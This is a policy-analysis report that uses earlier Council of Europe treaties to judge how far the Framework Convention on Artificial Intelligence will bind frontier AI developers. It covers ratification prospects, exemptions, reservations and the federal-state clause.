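# What earlier Council of Europe treaties predict about how far the AI convention reaches frontier developers

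## What the AI convention is and how to judge its reach

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI convention) is an international treaty in which governments promise to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 as number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series. Only states and the European Union can join, so whether it constrains the companies that train the most capable AI models depends first on what governments do with it. Governments have joined Council of Europe treaties, limited their commitments under them and ignored them for more than seventy years, and this record gives some basis for predicting what they will do with the AI convention.

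The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European countries, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is often confused with the European Union, and its explainer *Do not get confused* sets out the difference. All 27 EU states are members, as are non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The organisation includes the European Court of Human Rights. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly inside its member states, and its main legal tool is the treaty. The United States, Canada and Japan are observers, not members, according to the Council of Europe's membership list.

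### From signature to binding law

A Council of Europe treaty becomes binding on a state in stages. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopts the text and opens it for signature. A state signs to show that it intends to join. Signing creates one modest duty. Until the state makes clear that it will not join, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the Council of Europe Treaty Office's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020). A signatory formally gives its final consent to the obligations by ratifying the treaty. A state that neither negotiated nor signed the treaty can give the same consent by acceding to it, usually after an invitation.

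Ratification binds nobody until the treaty enters into force. The AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once that condition is met, it enters into force on the first day of the month after three full months have passed. If the condition were met on any day in January, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU. The convention therefore had no Parties yet in the strict sense, which covers only states (or the EU) that have ratified a treaty in force.

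A state can use a reservation to exclude or change the legal effect of part of a treaty for itself. It can use a declaration to explain how it reads a provision, or to provide something the treaty requires, such as a choice between two ways of meeting a duty. The AI convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, but requires every party to make a declaration.

Each treaty since 1965 has also come with an explanatory report, which comments on the text article by article. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the practice began after the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly asked governments to publish the negotiating papers of its treaties. The governments refused because the experts' working documents were confidential, but they agreed to a report that would not reveal who had argued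 for what. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers of the AI convention, the secretariat answered in April 2025 that states' positions were not open to the public. The explanatory report is therefore the fullest guide to what the negotiators meant, but its drafters state on the first page that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so a government or a court may depart from it.

### Why the duty stops at the state

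A treaty is an agreement between states, so a company does not sign it and cannot break it. The obligation reaches a company only in steps: the state ratifies the treaty, its parliament or a regulator makes a rule the company must obey, and an authority checks whether the company complies. A treaty's reach, in this sense, is the extent to which it leads to duties that a given company must meet and that someone checks.

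The convention can lose much of its effect at the second step. Most of its duties require Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), "maintain" lets a Party rely on laws it already has, and guidance, industry agreements and other measures without legal force may also count. A state could therefore ratify the convention, comply in full and change nothing for any company on its territory. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does put duties directly on companies, and the EU has declared that it will carry out the convention through that law. But the Act dates from June 2024 and the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, so a developer covered by the Act would have those duties even if the convention did not exist.

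Early drafts covered companies more directly. The first public draft, from June 2022, contained the concepts of "AI provider" and "AI user" and applied to public and private actors alike. The July 2023 draft dropped all of this, which Stoyanova counts among the ways negotiators lowered the protection offered. The earlier version would still have been a treaty between states, but each Party would have had to hold companies to the same rules as its own authorities.

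The choice of a framework convention, which is rare among Council of Europe treaties, had a similar effect. Such a treaty sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to carry them out. The committee that studied the options in 2020 saw three reasons to favour this form: detailed rules on AI might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. But the discretion that makes states more willing to join also lets them ask little of their companies afterwards.

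The convention reaches private companies more directly when they act on behalf of a public authority, because the state must then apply the whole convention to that work as if it were the state's own. This rule covers a benefits-advice system that a developer runs for a ministry under contract, but not the same developer's consumer chatbot.

### What the convention requires

The treaty's aim, set out in Article 1 (Council of Europe, 2024), is that activities "within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" should be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from design to retirement, and the explanatory report lists model building and fine-tuning among the activities it includes, so training a large model is in principle within the treaty's subject. The drafters did not mean to create new human rights or to regulate AI technology as such.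 The treaty has no specific provision on models that could help to make a biological weapon or escape their developer's control. It covers these risks only as threats to human rights (most obviously the right to life), democracy or the rule of law.

The substantive duties are in Chapters II to VI. Under the two general duties in Chapter II, parties must have measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their human rights obligations, and measures that seek to stop the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the courts. Chapter III adds principles on human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight (including ways to identify AI-generated content), accountability for harm, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation through supervised test environments.

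Chapter IV concerns the people AI systems affect. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, a Party must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to authorised bodies. Affected people must have enough information to contest a decision based on the system, and a way to complain to an authority. Parties must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

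Chapter V matters most for a frontier developer. Its only article, Article 16, requires Parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems repeatedly throughout their lifecycle. The measures must include monitoring and documentation and, "where appropriate", must require testing before first use and after significant changes. Each Party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Chapter VI covers non-discrimination, the needs of children and people with disabilities, public consultation and digital literacy.

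The convention's obligations vary in strength. Parties must "ensure" accountability, but they need only take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and they are only called upon to act on test environments. The convention sets no threshold of computing power, no list of forbidden systems, and no deadline for companies to report incidents. The obligations scale with the severity and probability of harm, and each Party decides how to adjust them.

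Article 3 then settles what falls under these duties and what does not:

- Article 3(1)(a): each Party applies the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf.
- Article 3(1)(b): each Party addresses the risks from all other private actors and files a private-actor declaration, in which it chooses between applying Chapters II to VI to them (full application) and taking "other appropriate measures".
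- Article 3(2), the national security exemption: a Party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests.
- Article 3(3), the research exemption: the convention leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Article 3(4), the defence exclusion: national defence lies outside the convention altogether, as it has lain outside the Council of Europe's remit since the founding Statute of 1949.

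### The developers and the five questions

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California. Others are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Europe has few. Mistral AI is in Paris, and Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. Most frontier developers are therefore based outside the territory of the Council of Europe, which made the AI convention.

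For any one of these companies, five questions decide how much of the convention arrives.

1. Does the convention bind the state? The developer's home state is the obvious one to check, but it is not the only one. The EU's declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, a formula that turns on where the system goes and not on where the company sits.
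2. What has the state reserved? A reservation can remove part of a treaty for one state while leaving it whole for the others.
3. What has the state declared about private companies? Full application and other measures can lead to very different duties for the same firm.
4. Do the security, defence or research exemptions apply? This is a question about an activity and not about a company. One model may fall under the convention as a consumer product and outside it when an intelligence agency uses it.
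5. Who checks? The convention has a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, to which each Party must report within two years of joining. It also obliges each Party to have an independent oversight mechanism at home.

The order matters because if a state is not bound by the convention, the other four questions are irrelevant for that state. The United States signed on the day the convention opened but had not ratified it by late October 2026, so for now an American developer need only consider the law of the places where it does business. Where the state is bound, the answers to the next three questions narrow what the company might have to do. The last question is whether anyone would notice if it did not comply.

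### Choosing the precedents

By 2020 the Council of Europe had concluded more than 220 treaties. Most of them don't help predict the AI convention's reach, such as those on calculating time limits and on the military service of people with several nationalities. A treaty is a useful precedent if it shares at least one of three features with the AI convention.

One factor in the convention's reach is its openness to states outside Europe, where most frontier developers are. Most Council of Europe treaties are open to such states in principle. According to the Council of Europe's *Participation of Non-member States*, however, a state that took no part in the negotiations generally needs an invitation agreed by all existing Parties, and the invitation lapses after five years. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, helped negotiate the AI convention and can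 sign and ratify it without an invitation. China took no part in the negotiations, so it would have to wait until the convention enters into force and then obtain the consent of every Party. Older treaties that invited distant states show how many went on to ratify.

Another feature of the AI convention is that it depends on the conduct of private companies. The 1981 data protection convention, known as Convention 108, concerns any business that processes personal data. The convention on the manipulation of sports competitions affects betting operators. It opened for signature in September 2014 but entered into force only in September 2019, which is a reason for caution when a government presents its signature as an achievement. The last feature is an exemption for national security, and earlier treaties with such a clause show how broadly governments use it. Convention 108 has all three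 features, so it is an unusually close match. Other treaties each bear on one question and should not count as evidence on the rest.

The most obvious weakness of reasoning from these precedents is the small number of cases. Only a handful of treaties remain after applying the three tests, and they are not independent, because largely the same governments decide on each. The record can support rough claims such as "this usually takes years" or "states rarely give this up", but not a percentage.

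The treaties' subjects also differ. Few governments have a strategic interest in match-fixing, but a government with a leading AI developer in its territory may see the company as an asset in competition with other states. Such governments would therefore probably be more reluctant than the precedents suggest, though the precedents cannot show how much more.

The hardest problem in using earlier treaties to predict the AI convention's reach is that drafters learn from them. In April 2013 the member governments told the committees in charge of existing conventions to look for obstacles to ratification and for reservations that weaken a treaty in practice. In 2017 they adopted new model clauses, which let drafters either prohibit reservations or permit only those on a closed list. The AI convention permits only one. Counting reservations would still understate how much freedom it leaves states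 compared with its predecessors, because the negotiators made room for national preferences elsewhere, above all in Article 3(1)(b), which lets each Party choose how to deal with private companies and change that choice at any time. The fair comparison is between all the freedom a state had under an older treaty and all the freedom it has under this one, whatever its legal form. Some old failures may not recur, partly because each government must publicly declare its choice about private companies.

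## Whether a developer's home state will be bound

Judging by the history of Council of Europe treaties, the AI convention will probably enter into force before the end of the decade, but the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, will probably not be a Party when it does. A handful of small states can bring one of these treaties into force even if no country with a large AI industry ratifies it.

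### Where the convention stands

The latest government to sign was Albania's, on 15 June 2026, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced as the 21st signature. The EU's ratification a month earlier was still the only one in late October. The EU needed twenty months to get from signature to ratification, and the European Parliament had to consent on the way. It did so by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (The headline is misleading: the EU had signed in September 2024, and the vote cleared the way for ratification.)

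The Council of Europe's page about the convention already lists the EU under "Parties", although the treaty is not yet in force. Article 30(3) (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, and four are still missing. At least three of those four must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member.

No EU country has signed the convention. The EU itself negotiated it, under a treaty power that covers agreements likely to affect the EU's common rules, as the Commission's proposal on EU Monitor explains. The later proposal to conclude the convention, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), provides for the EU to carry it out "exclusively" through its own legislation. Of the Council of Europe's 46 members, 19 are outside the EU, and 15 of those have signed. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

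The three necessary member states will therefore almost certainly come from these fifteen:

- seven countries that have applied to join the EU: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine;
- three that take over much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area: Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway;
- Andorra, Armenia, San Marino, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

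Of these states, only the United Kingdom hosts a leading frontier laboratory, and that laboratory has an American owner. For most of the others, ratification should be a small burden at home. Applicants to join the EU must eventually adopt the AI Act anyway, and Article 27(2) allows Parties bound by EU rules to keep applying those rules among themselves. But these states gain little from ratifying, so they have little reason to hurry.

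The convention could enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, if the four missing ratifications all arrived by mid-December 2026 and the three-month waiting period ended in mid-March. Nothing suggests that four governments are about to act in the same fortnight. To be in force by its third anniversary, in September 2027, the convention needs its fifth ratification by the end of May 2027. For the fifth anniversary, the deadline is the end of May 2029.

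Some web pages report that all this has already happened. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article on the site of the AI auditing firm BABL AI, includes an August 2025 update saying that the convention had received enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova, to enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch government's entry for the convention contradicts all of this. Fourteen months after the update, none of the four had ratified, and France had not signed.

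### How long earlier treaties took

The best single source for older treaties is CVCE's *List of the Council of Europe's treaties (1949-2006)* (2013), which republishes the Treaty Office's own list as of May 2006. It gives each treaty's opening date, threshold for entry into force and date of entry into force. Dates after May 2006 come from other sources, and a reader who needs one to the exact day should check it with the Treaty Office.

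| Treaty | Opened | Ratifications needed | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 (data protection) | Jan 1981 | 5 | Oct 1985 | 56 |
| National minorities | Feb 1995 | 12 | Feb 1998 | 36 |
| Oviedo (biomedicine) | Apr 1997 | 5, including 4 member states | Dec 1999 | 32 |
| Corruption (criminal law) | Jan 1999 | 14 | Jul 2002 | 41 |
| Corruption (civil law) | Nov 1999 | 14 | Nov 2003 | 48 |
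| Budapest (cybercrime) | Nov 2001 | 5, including 3 member states | Jul 2004 | 31 |
| Trafficking in human beings | May 2005 | 10, including 8 member states | Feb 2008 | 33 |
| Lanzarote (sexual abuse of children) | Oct 2007 | 5, including 3 member states | Jul 2010 | 32 |
| Access to official documents | Jun 2009 | 10 | Dec 2020 | 137 |
| Istanbul (violence against women) | May 2011 | 10, including 8 member states | Aug 2014 | 39 |
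| Medicrime (fake medicines) | Oct 2011 | 5, including 3 member states | Jan 2016 | 50 |
| Macolin (match-fixing) | Sep 2014 | 5, including 3 member states | Sep 2019 | 59 |
| Product liability | Jan 1977 | 3 | never | – |
| Lugano (environmental liability) | Jun 1993 | 3 | never | – |
| Environmental crime | Nov 1998 | 3 | never | – |
| Convention 108+ (2018 protocol) | Oct 2018 | all Parties to Convention 108, or 38 from October 2023 | still waiting | – |

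Of the twelve treaties that entered into force, five had done so by month 36 (42%) and eleven by month 60 (92%). Including the four that failed to enter into force lowers the shares to five in sixteen (31%) and eleven in sixteen (69%). The true odds for a new treaty probably lie between these figures. Leaving out the failures assumes that the treaty will enter into force, while including them gives failure too much weight because those four were selected only because they failed.

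The CVCE list gives a fairer measure of outright failure. Of the 180 treaties and protocols on it that opened for signature at least five years before May 2006, 23 (about one in eight) had no date of entry into force. A few of the 23 are protocols that later ones superseded, so the share of real failures is somewhat lower.

A low ratification threshold does not guarantee that a treaty enters into force quickly, or at all. Four treaties in the table have the same threshold as the AI convention, and they took 31, 32, 50 and 59 months to enter into force. The three treaties that never entered into force each needed only three ratifications. The threshold evidently matters less than whether governments want the treaty enough to ratify it.

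In December 2026, 27 months after opening for signature, the AI convention had one ratification, well behind the pace of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Budapest received its fifth in March 2004, at month 28, when Lithuania followed Albania, Croatia, Estonia and Hungary, according to EDRi's *Entry into force of Convention on Cybercrime* (2004). The Macolin Convention is a closer match. It took nearly five years to gain its first five Parties, Norway, Portugal, Ukraine, Moldova and Switzerland, four of which have now signed the AI convention.

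Both precedents show that small or medium-sized states can bring a treaty into force without the rest. None of the first five states to ratify the Budapest Convention was in the EU in March 2004, although three joined within weeks. EU countries could ratify most earlier treaties individually, but they count as a single ratification of the AI convention, which makes a fifth ratification harder to reach. A fifth therefore seems more likely in 2028 or 2029 than by May 2027.

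### Whether treaties that cost companies money do worse

Treaties on product liability, environmental liability and environmental crime would all have cost industry money. If governments generally avoid such treaties, they might avoid the AI convention too.

The Council of Europe Treaty Office's summaries cover four treaties on civil liability, two of which have entered into force. The 1959 treaty on compulsory motor insurance took ten years to enter into force, and the 1962 treaty on hotel-keepers' liability for their guests' property took about four. The other two, on damage caused by motor vehicles (1973) and on products that injure or kill (1977), still need a third ratification. Lugano has not entered into force either, as the field for that date was still blank in May 2026 in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Civil Liability for damage*. Hinteregger (2009), in *International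 and supranational systems of environmental liability in Europe*, counted only nine states that had signed it in sixteen years.

Both successful treaties imposed a cost that someone could calculate in advance. Motorists could insure, and a hotel's liability normally stopped at the equivalent of 3,000 gold francs. The unsuccessful treaties made keepers of vehicles, manufacturers or operators of dangerous plants pay for harm without proof of fault. Treaties that regulate a business without making it pay for every injury have done fairly well. One restricting certain detergents, opened in 1968, entered into force in 29 months, and one on cross-border television took 48. Convention 108, Medicrime and Macolin, which all affect companies, each took between three and five years.

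The liability treaties also competed with European directives. The European Community adopted one on defective products in 1985, and its successor, the EU, adopted others on environmental liability in 2004 and environmental crime in 2008. These directives left most of the governments that might have ratified the treaties with little reason to do so. EU law still made manufacturers strictly liable, so a company that took the failure of the 1977 treaty to mean it was safe from strict liability would have been wrong. In 2025 the Council of Europe tried again with a new convention on environmental crime. It needs ten ratifications to enter into force, eight of them from member states, according to Stop Ecocide's *‘Tantamount to Ecocide’* (2025).

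The AI convention resembles the regulatory treaties more than the liability ones. It requires Parties to have ways of holding people and organisations to account for harm, but the Council of Europe's explanatory report lists civil and criminal liability only among the measures a Party may choose. The convention does not oblige governments to make developers pay for damage regardless of fault. It therefore lacks the feature that seems to have made the earlier liability treaties fail, which removes much of what developers would have had to fear from ratification.

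### The United States and the other states with developers

For frontier developers, which states ratify the convention matters more than when it enters into force. Six of the signatories either host notable AI companies or have announced relevant plans: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland. All six also signed the Budapest Convention, an earlier Council of Europe technology treaty, on the day it opened in November 2001, and all six eventually ratified it, so their record on that treaty offers a comparison.

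| State | Signed the AI convention | Ratified Budapest | Years from signing to ratifying Budapest | AI convention, if the delay were the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Sep 2024 | 2006 | 4.6 | 2029 |
| United States | Sep 2024 | 2006 | 4.8 | 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Sep 2024 | 2011 | 9.5 | 2034 |
| Switzerland | Mar 2025 | 2011 | 9.8 | 2035 |
| Japan | Feb 2025 | 2012 | 10.6 | 2035 |
| Canada | Feb 2025 | 2015 | 13.6 | 2038 |

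The last column is an illustration. The Budapest Convention required states to create new crimes and give their police new powers, as EDRi noted at the time, and few governments could do that quickly. The AI convention lets a government rely on existing laws, so a willing one could move much faster. But the Budapest Convention also gave governments help they wanted from foreign police in getting electronic evidence. The AI convention has no comparable benefit, and that probably matters more to a government with a crowded legislative timetable.

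In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty of this kind only after two thirds of the Senate has consented. The Senate consented to the Budapest Convention, which was mostly about criminals. Convention 108, the data protection treaty, never reached the Senate because the United States has never signed it. It would have obliged the country to protect personal data across the whole economy, which no federal statute does. Two treaties are little evidence, but they suggest that American governments join treaties that help their prosecutors and stay out of those that would regulate their companies.

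Of the other signatories from outside the Council of Europe, Canada, Japan and Israel also did not join Convention 108. Uruguay joined in 2013, the first country outside Europe to do so.

Current American politics make ratification even less likely. The Biden administration signed the AI convention in its last months, but the Trump administration has since opposed international rules on AI. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that September one of its officials told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Neither action concerned the Council of Europe, and the Dutch database still listed the American signature in October 2026. Even so, this administration seems unlikely to ask two thirds of the Senate to approve the convention. A later president could take it up, perhaps using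 the reservation for federal states. On the Budapest timetable, ratification would come in 2029 at the earliest.

At first sight, the United Kingdom looks more likely to be bound. It signed the treaty on the opening day, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would strengthen protections for human rights and the rule of law (quoted in Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*). The UK constitution also makes ratification easy, because the government may ratify a treaty after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, unless either House objects.

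British governments are slow to ratify because they prefer to change domestic law first. After signing, they took nine and a half years to ratify the Budapest Convention and ten to ratify the Istanbul Convention (2012 to 2022). They never signed the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine. If Britain ratified the AI convention early, it would have to rely on existing law, so ratification would add little to what Google DeepMind must already do.

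In February 2025 the Swiss government announced that it would ratify the convention and adapt Swiss law to it, and asked for draft legislation to be ready for consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament must then pass the law, and voters can demand a referendum on it. Switzerland is therefore likely to become a Party, but not quickly, and probably not among the first five.

When it signed the AI convention, Norway went further than most signatories by choosing to apply the main chapters to private companies. It took less time to ratify the Budapest Convention than any of the other five countries, and it was one of the first Parties to the Macolin Convention. Among member states with a substantial technology sector, Norway is the most likely to help bring the AI convention into force, but no leading frontier developer has its headquarters there.

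Canada and Japan signed the convention on the same day in February 2025. Canada's proposed AI law had lapsed a month earlier, when Parliament was prorogued, so Canada has no comprehensive AI statute to support ratification. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes the technology and contains no penalties for companies. That could help Japan ratify, since the convention accepts measures without legal force. But both countries were slow to ratify the Budapest Convention, and they may be slow to ratify this one.

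### Why China is further away

China cannot sign the convention because it did not take part in the negotiations. The same is true of South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, which all have fairly significant AI companies. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe can sign, but six of them have not: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

Under Article 31, such states can be invited to join only if the Parties consent unanimously and the Committee of Ministers also votes in favour. That vote needs a two-thirds majority and the support of every Party with a seat on the Committee. Any Party, including the EU, can therefore block an invitation, as could Ukraine if it ratifies.

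Europe's objections would matter only if China asked to join, which seems unlikely. When it saw a benefit, China did join the convention on mutual assistance in tax matters, which the Council of Europe drew up with the OECD. But it stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and backed a separate United Nations treaty. It has followed the same course on AI. In July 2025 its premier proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. The AI convention will therefore probably not affect Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI at home for the foreseeable future. It would affect them only where they sell abroad.

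### Leaving after ratification

A state that has ratified can also withdraw. Article 35 lets any Party denounce the convention at any time, without giving reasons, by writing to the Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed, so a government could be out within four months.

Governments rarely leave Council of Europe treaties, but the Istanbul Convention on violence against women shows that they will leave one that has become the subject of a domestic political fight. Turkey was the first country to ratify it, in 2012. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced Turkey's withdrawal by presidential decision in March 2021, and it took effect on 1 July, under a clause with the same three-month notice period as Article 35 of the AI convention.

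Latvia came close to leaving the same treaty. It completed its ratification in January 2024, and its parliament voted to withdraw in October 2025, during the same parliamentary term. The president sent the law back, and within days parliament put off the decision for a year, until after the next election.

When a state leaves a convention, duties it has written into domestic law can survive. Turkey kept its 2012 statute on violence against women after leaving the Istanbul Convention. A company under the EU's AI Act would likewise keep its obligations, because the Act does not depend on the AI convention. A developer's duties would be much less secure in a country that had met the convention only through voluntary measures, since a government can drop those as easily as it adopted them.

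A signatory that has not ratified the AI convention can get out even more quickly, by sending the depositary a letter saying that it does not intend to become a Party. This ends its duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States sent such letters in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court and in 2019 for the Arms Trade Treaty.

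## What states can leave out by reservation

A state that ratifies the AI convention can exclude almost nothing from it by reservation. Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states, and it would change little for a frontier developer, even in the United States. Most earlier Council of Europe treaties gave governments more room to make reservations. But where a treaty allowed few or none, governments often limited their commitments through declarations instead, which are harder to police.

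### How earlier treaties handled reservations

If a treaty has no rule on reservations, general treaty law lets a state make any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Council of Europe drafters have increasingly written their own rules. According to Polakiewicz's *Treaty-making in the Council of Europe* (1999), negotiators usually agree in committee which reservations to allow and then name them in the text. Sia Spiliopoulou Akermark's *Reservation Clauses in Treaties Concluded within the Council of Europe* (1999) sorts some 133 treaties by how they handle reservations. Her notes list 45 that allow specified reservations, 19 that ban them and 57 that have no rule on them, though 34 of those 57 are protocols to other treaties.

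The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) is more permissive than most. Under Article 57, a state may make a reservation to any particular provision if a law already in force on its territory conflicts with it. The reservation must not be "of a general character" and must include a brief statement of the law concerned. Some governments have used this rule to keep conflicting laws temporarily. When Lithuania ratified in June 1995, it made a one-year reservation for a law that let prosecutors order detention. Portugal made a reservation in 1978 to protect its nationalisations from challenge, and withdrew it in 1987 after changing its constitution and laws.

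Article 42 of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime allows states to make reservations to nine provisions and no others. Overheid.nl's *Convention on Cybercrime*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists what each Party chose. Andorra used five of the nine reservations and the United States used six. Most of these reservations narrow an offence slightly. Several states, for example, need not treat sexual images of adults who look like minors as child pornography. But no state can use a reservation to avoid the basic duty to make hacking a crime.

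A closed list of permitted reservations does not protect a treaty if the list covers the treaty's most important duties, as it did in the 1977 European Convention on the Suppression of Terrorism. The convention's main purpose was to stop governments from refusing extradition for crimes such as hijacking and hostage-taking on the ground that they were political. Article 13 let a state reserve the right to keep refusing whenever it considered the offence political, provided it gave due weight to particularly serious aspects, such as danger to many lives. In 1988 Greece reserved the right to refuse extradition of anyone prosecuted for "action in favour of freedom". Such reservations proved hard to remove. The Committee of Ministers asked governments in 2004 to consider withdrawing problematic reservations to counter-terrorism treaties, and it was still receiving a revised list of them in 2009,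 according to its *Reinforcing the effectiveness of Council of Europe treaty law* (2011).

Drafters have also set expiry dates for reservations. Two treaties on children's status, from 1967 and 1975, limited each reservation to five years unless renewed. Several governments forgot to renew theirs but insisted on keeping them, and the Council of Europe's committee of legal advisers could not agree whether the reservations had lapsed. The treaty office eventually accepted late renewals unless another Party objected within ninety days. The 1999 criminal law convention on corruption is stricter. A state may make reservations to no more than five provisions, each reservation lasts three years, and a government that wants to keep one must justify it to the monitoring body.

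The European Social Charter lets states choose which provisions to accept, subject to a minimum. The 1961 version required a state to accept at least ten articles or 45 of the 72 numbered paragraphs, including most of a compulsory core. The 1996 revision raised the minimum to 16 articles or 63 of 98 paragraphs, but the minimum share of paragraphs barely changed, from 63% to 64%. States can accept more provisions later. Belgium and Estonia have each done so since ratifying the revised Charter, but they added only a handful to the large majority they had already accepted. States therefore seem to make most of their commitment when they ratify.

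States may still make reservations to a treaty that lets them choose which articles to accept. Burek (2023), in *Treaty flexibility unilaterally boosted*, found that they did so with the Charters, and that the monitoring committee generally treated these reservations like those to any other treaty.

Convention 108, the 1981 data protection treaty, bans all reservations but lets each Party narrow or widen the treaty's scope by declaration. Of the 19 treaties that ban reservations, Spiliopoulou Akermark's notes list five, including Convention 108, that offer governments some other kind of choice.

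### Do reservations weaken treaties?

Negotiators allow reservations because they expect more states to join as a result. In *The Modification of Multilateral Conventions by Means of "Negotiated Reservations"*, Gormley (1971) described a conflict between keeping a treaty whole and letting as many states as possible ratify it. He thought the Council of Europe had found a good compromise, because its negotiators decided in advance which parts were inessential, which avoided later arguments about whether a reservation had gone too far. The 1977 terrorism convention shows the weakness of this view, because its negotiators made the essential part optional.

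Later research gives some support to a favourable view of reservations. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in 2006 that reservations are one of several tools, along with withdrawal clauses, that governments use to manage the risk of committing themselves. In 2007 the political scientist Eric Neumayer found that liberal democracies attached more reservations to human rights treaties than other governments did, the opposite of what one would expect if reservations were mainly a device for insincere governments. This is probably because governments whose courts may enforce a treaty have more reason to read it closely.

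The argument against reservations is that some are very broad. Several governments accepted the United Nations convention on discrimination against women only where it agreed with Islamic law, so other Parties could not tell what those governments had accepted. Neumayer's finding does not answer this objection, because a count of reservations gives trivial and sweeping ones the same weight. The count also cannot show how many governments would have stayed out if the treaty had allowed no reservations.

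Before the United States ratified the Budapest Convention, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended six reservations and five declarations in *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005), and concluded that with these the country would need no new legislation. The other Parties gained American help with electronic evidence and gave up very little, because American law already covered nearly everything the treaty required.

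The same bargain would be worse for the other Parties to the AI convention, because the convention offers no such help. Almost all of its value comes from what each state does at home, so a state that joined and changed nothing would give the others little.

Kelebogile Zvobgo, Wayne Sandholtz and Suzie Mulesky (2020) found that governments are more likely to make reservations to provisions that impose strong, precise duties requiring action at home. The AI convention has few provisions of that kind. The negotiators may therefore have given up little by banning most reservations, so the ban is weak evidence that governments intend to do much.

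### The reservation for federal states

Article 33 of the AI convention lets a federal state take on the treaty's obligations in a way that fits the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. A state can make this reservation only when it signs the treaty or when it ratifies or otherwise consents to it. Among the signatories, the United States, Canada and Switzerland are the obvious candidates. The reservation is not open to the United Kingdom, which is not a federation, or to the EU, because Article 34 offers it to "any State".

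Federal clauses are rare in Council of Europe treaties. The negotiators of Convention 108 considered one and dropped it. In international law, a federal state is normally responsible for its whole territory, and it cannot excuse a breach by pointing out that a province or canton had the power to act. A federal clause relaxes that rule for only some Parties, so the Parties no longer have equal obligations.

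The closest precedent is Article 41 of the Budapest Convention. When the United States ratified the treaty in September 2006, it used this article to reserve the right to take on the treaty's duties about crimes and police powers "in a manner consistent with its fundamental principles of federalism". The State Department's explanation, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), gave a narrow reason. Federal criminal law generally applies only where there is a foreign, interstate or other federal interest. An attack on a single computer that did not go through the internet might involve no such interest, in which case only state law would apply. Without the reservation, Congress would have had to make that conduct a federal crime.

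The two clauses are similar, but the newer one has fewer safeguards.

| | Budapest Convention, Article 41 | AI convention, Article 33 |
|---|---|---|
| What must still apply | Cooperation with other Parties | The convention as a whole, for the central government |
| Limit on how much a state can exclude | It must not remove or substantially reduce the duties on crimes and police powers | None stated |
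| Duty towards constituent states | Inform them, with a favourable opinion, and encourage action | The same |

If the United States ratified the AI convention, it could therefore claim a wider exemption than it had under the Budapest Convention. The effect on developers can be worked out from the law in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. In September 2025 the state adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

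A federal reservation would not change California's SB 53, and the companies would still have to obey it. But California would have no treaty duty to keep the law. If the state repealed it, other Parties would find it hard to accuse the United States of a breach on that ground. The federal government could also cite SB 53 in its reports as a measure that gives effect to the convention, without promising that the law would survive.

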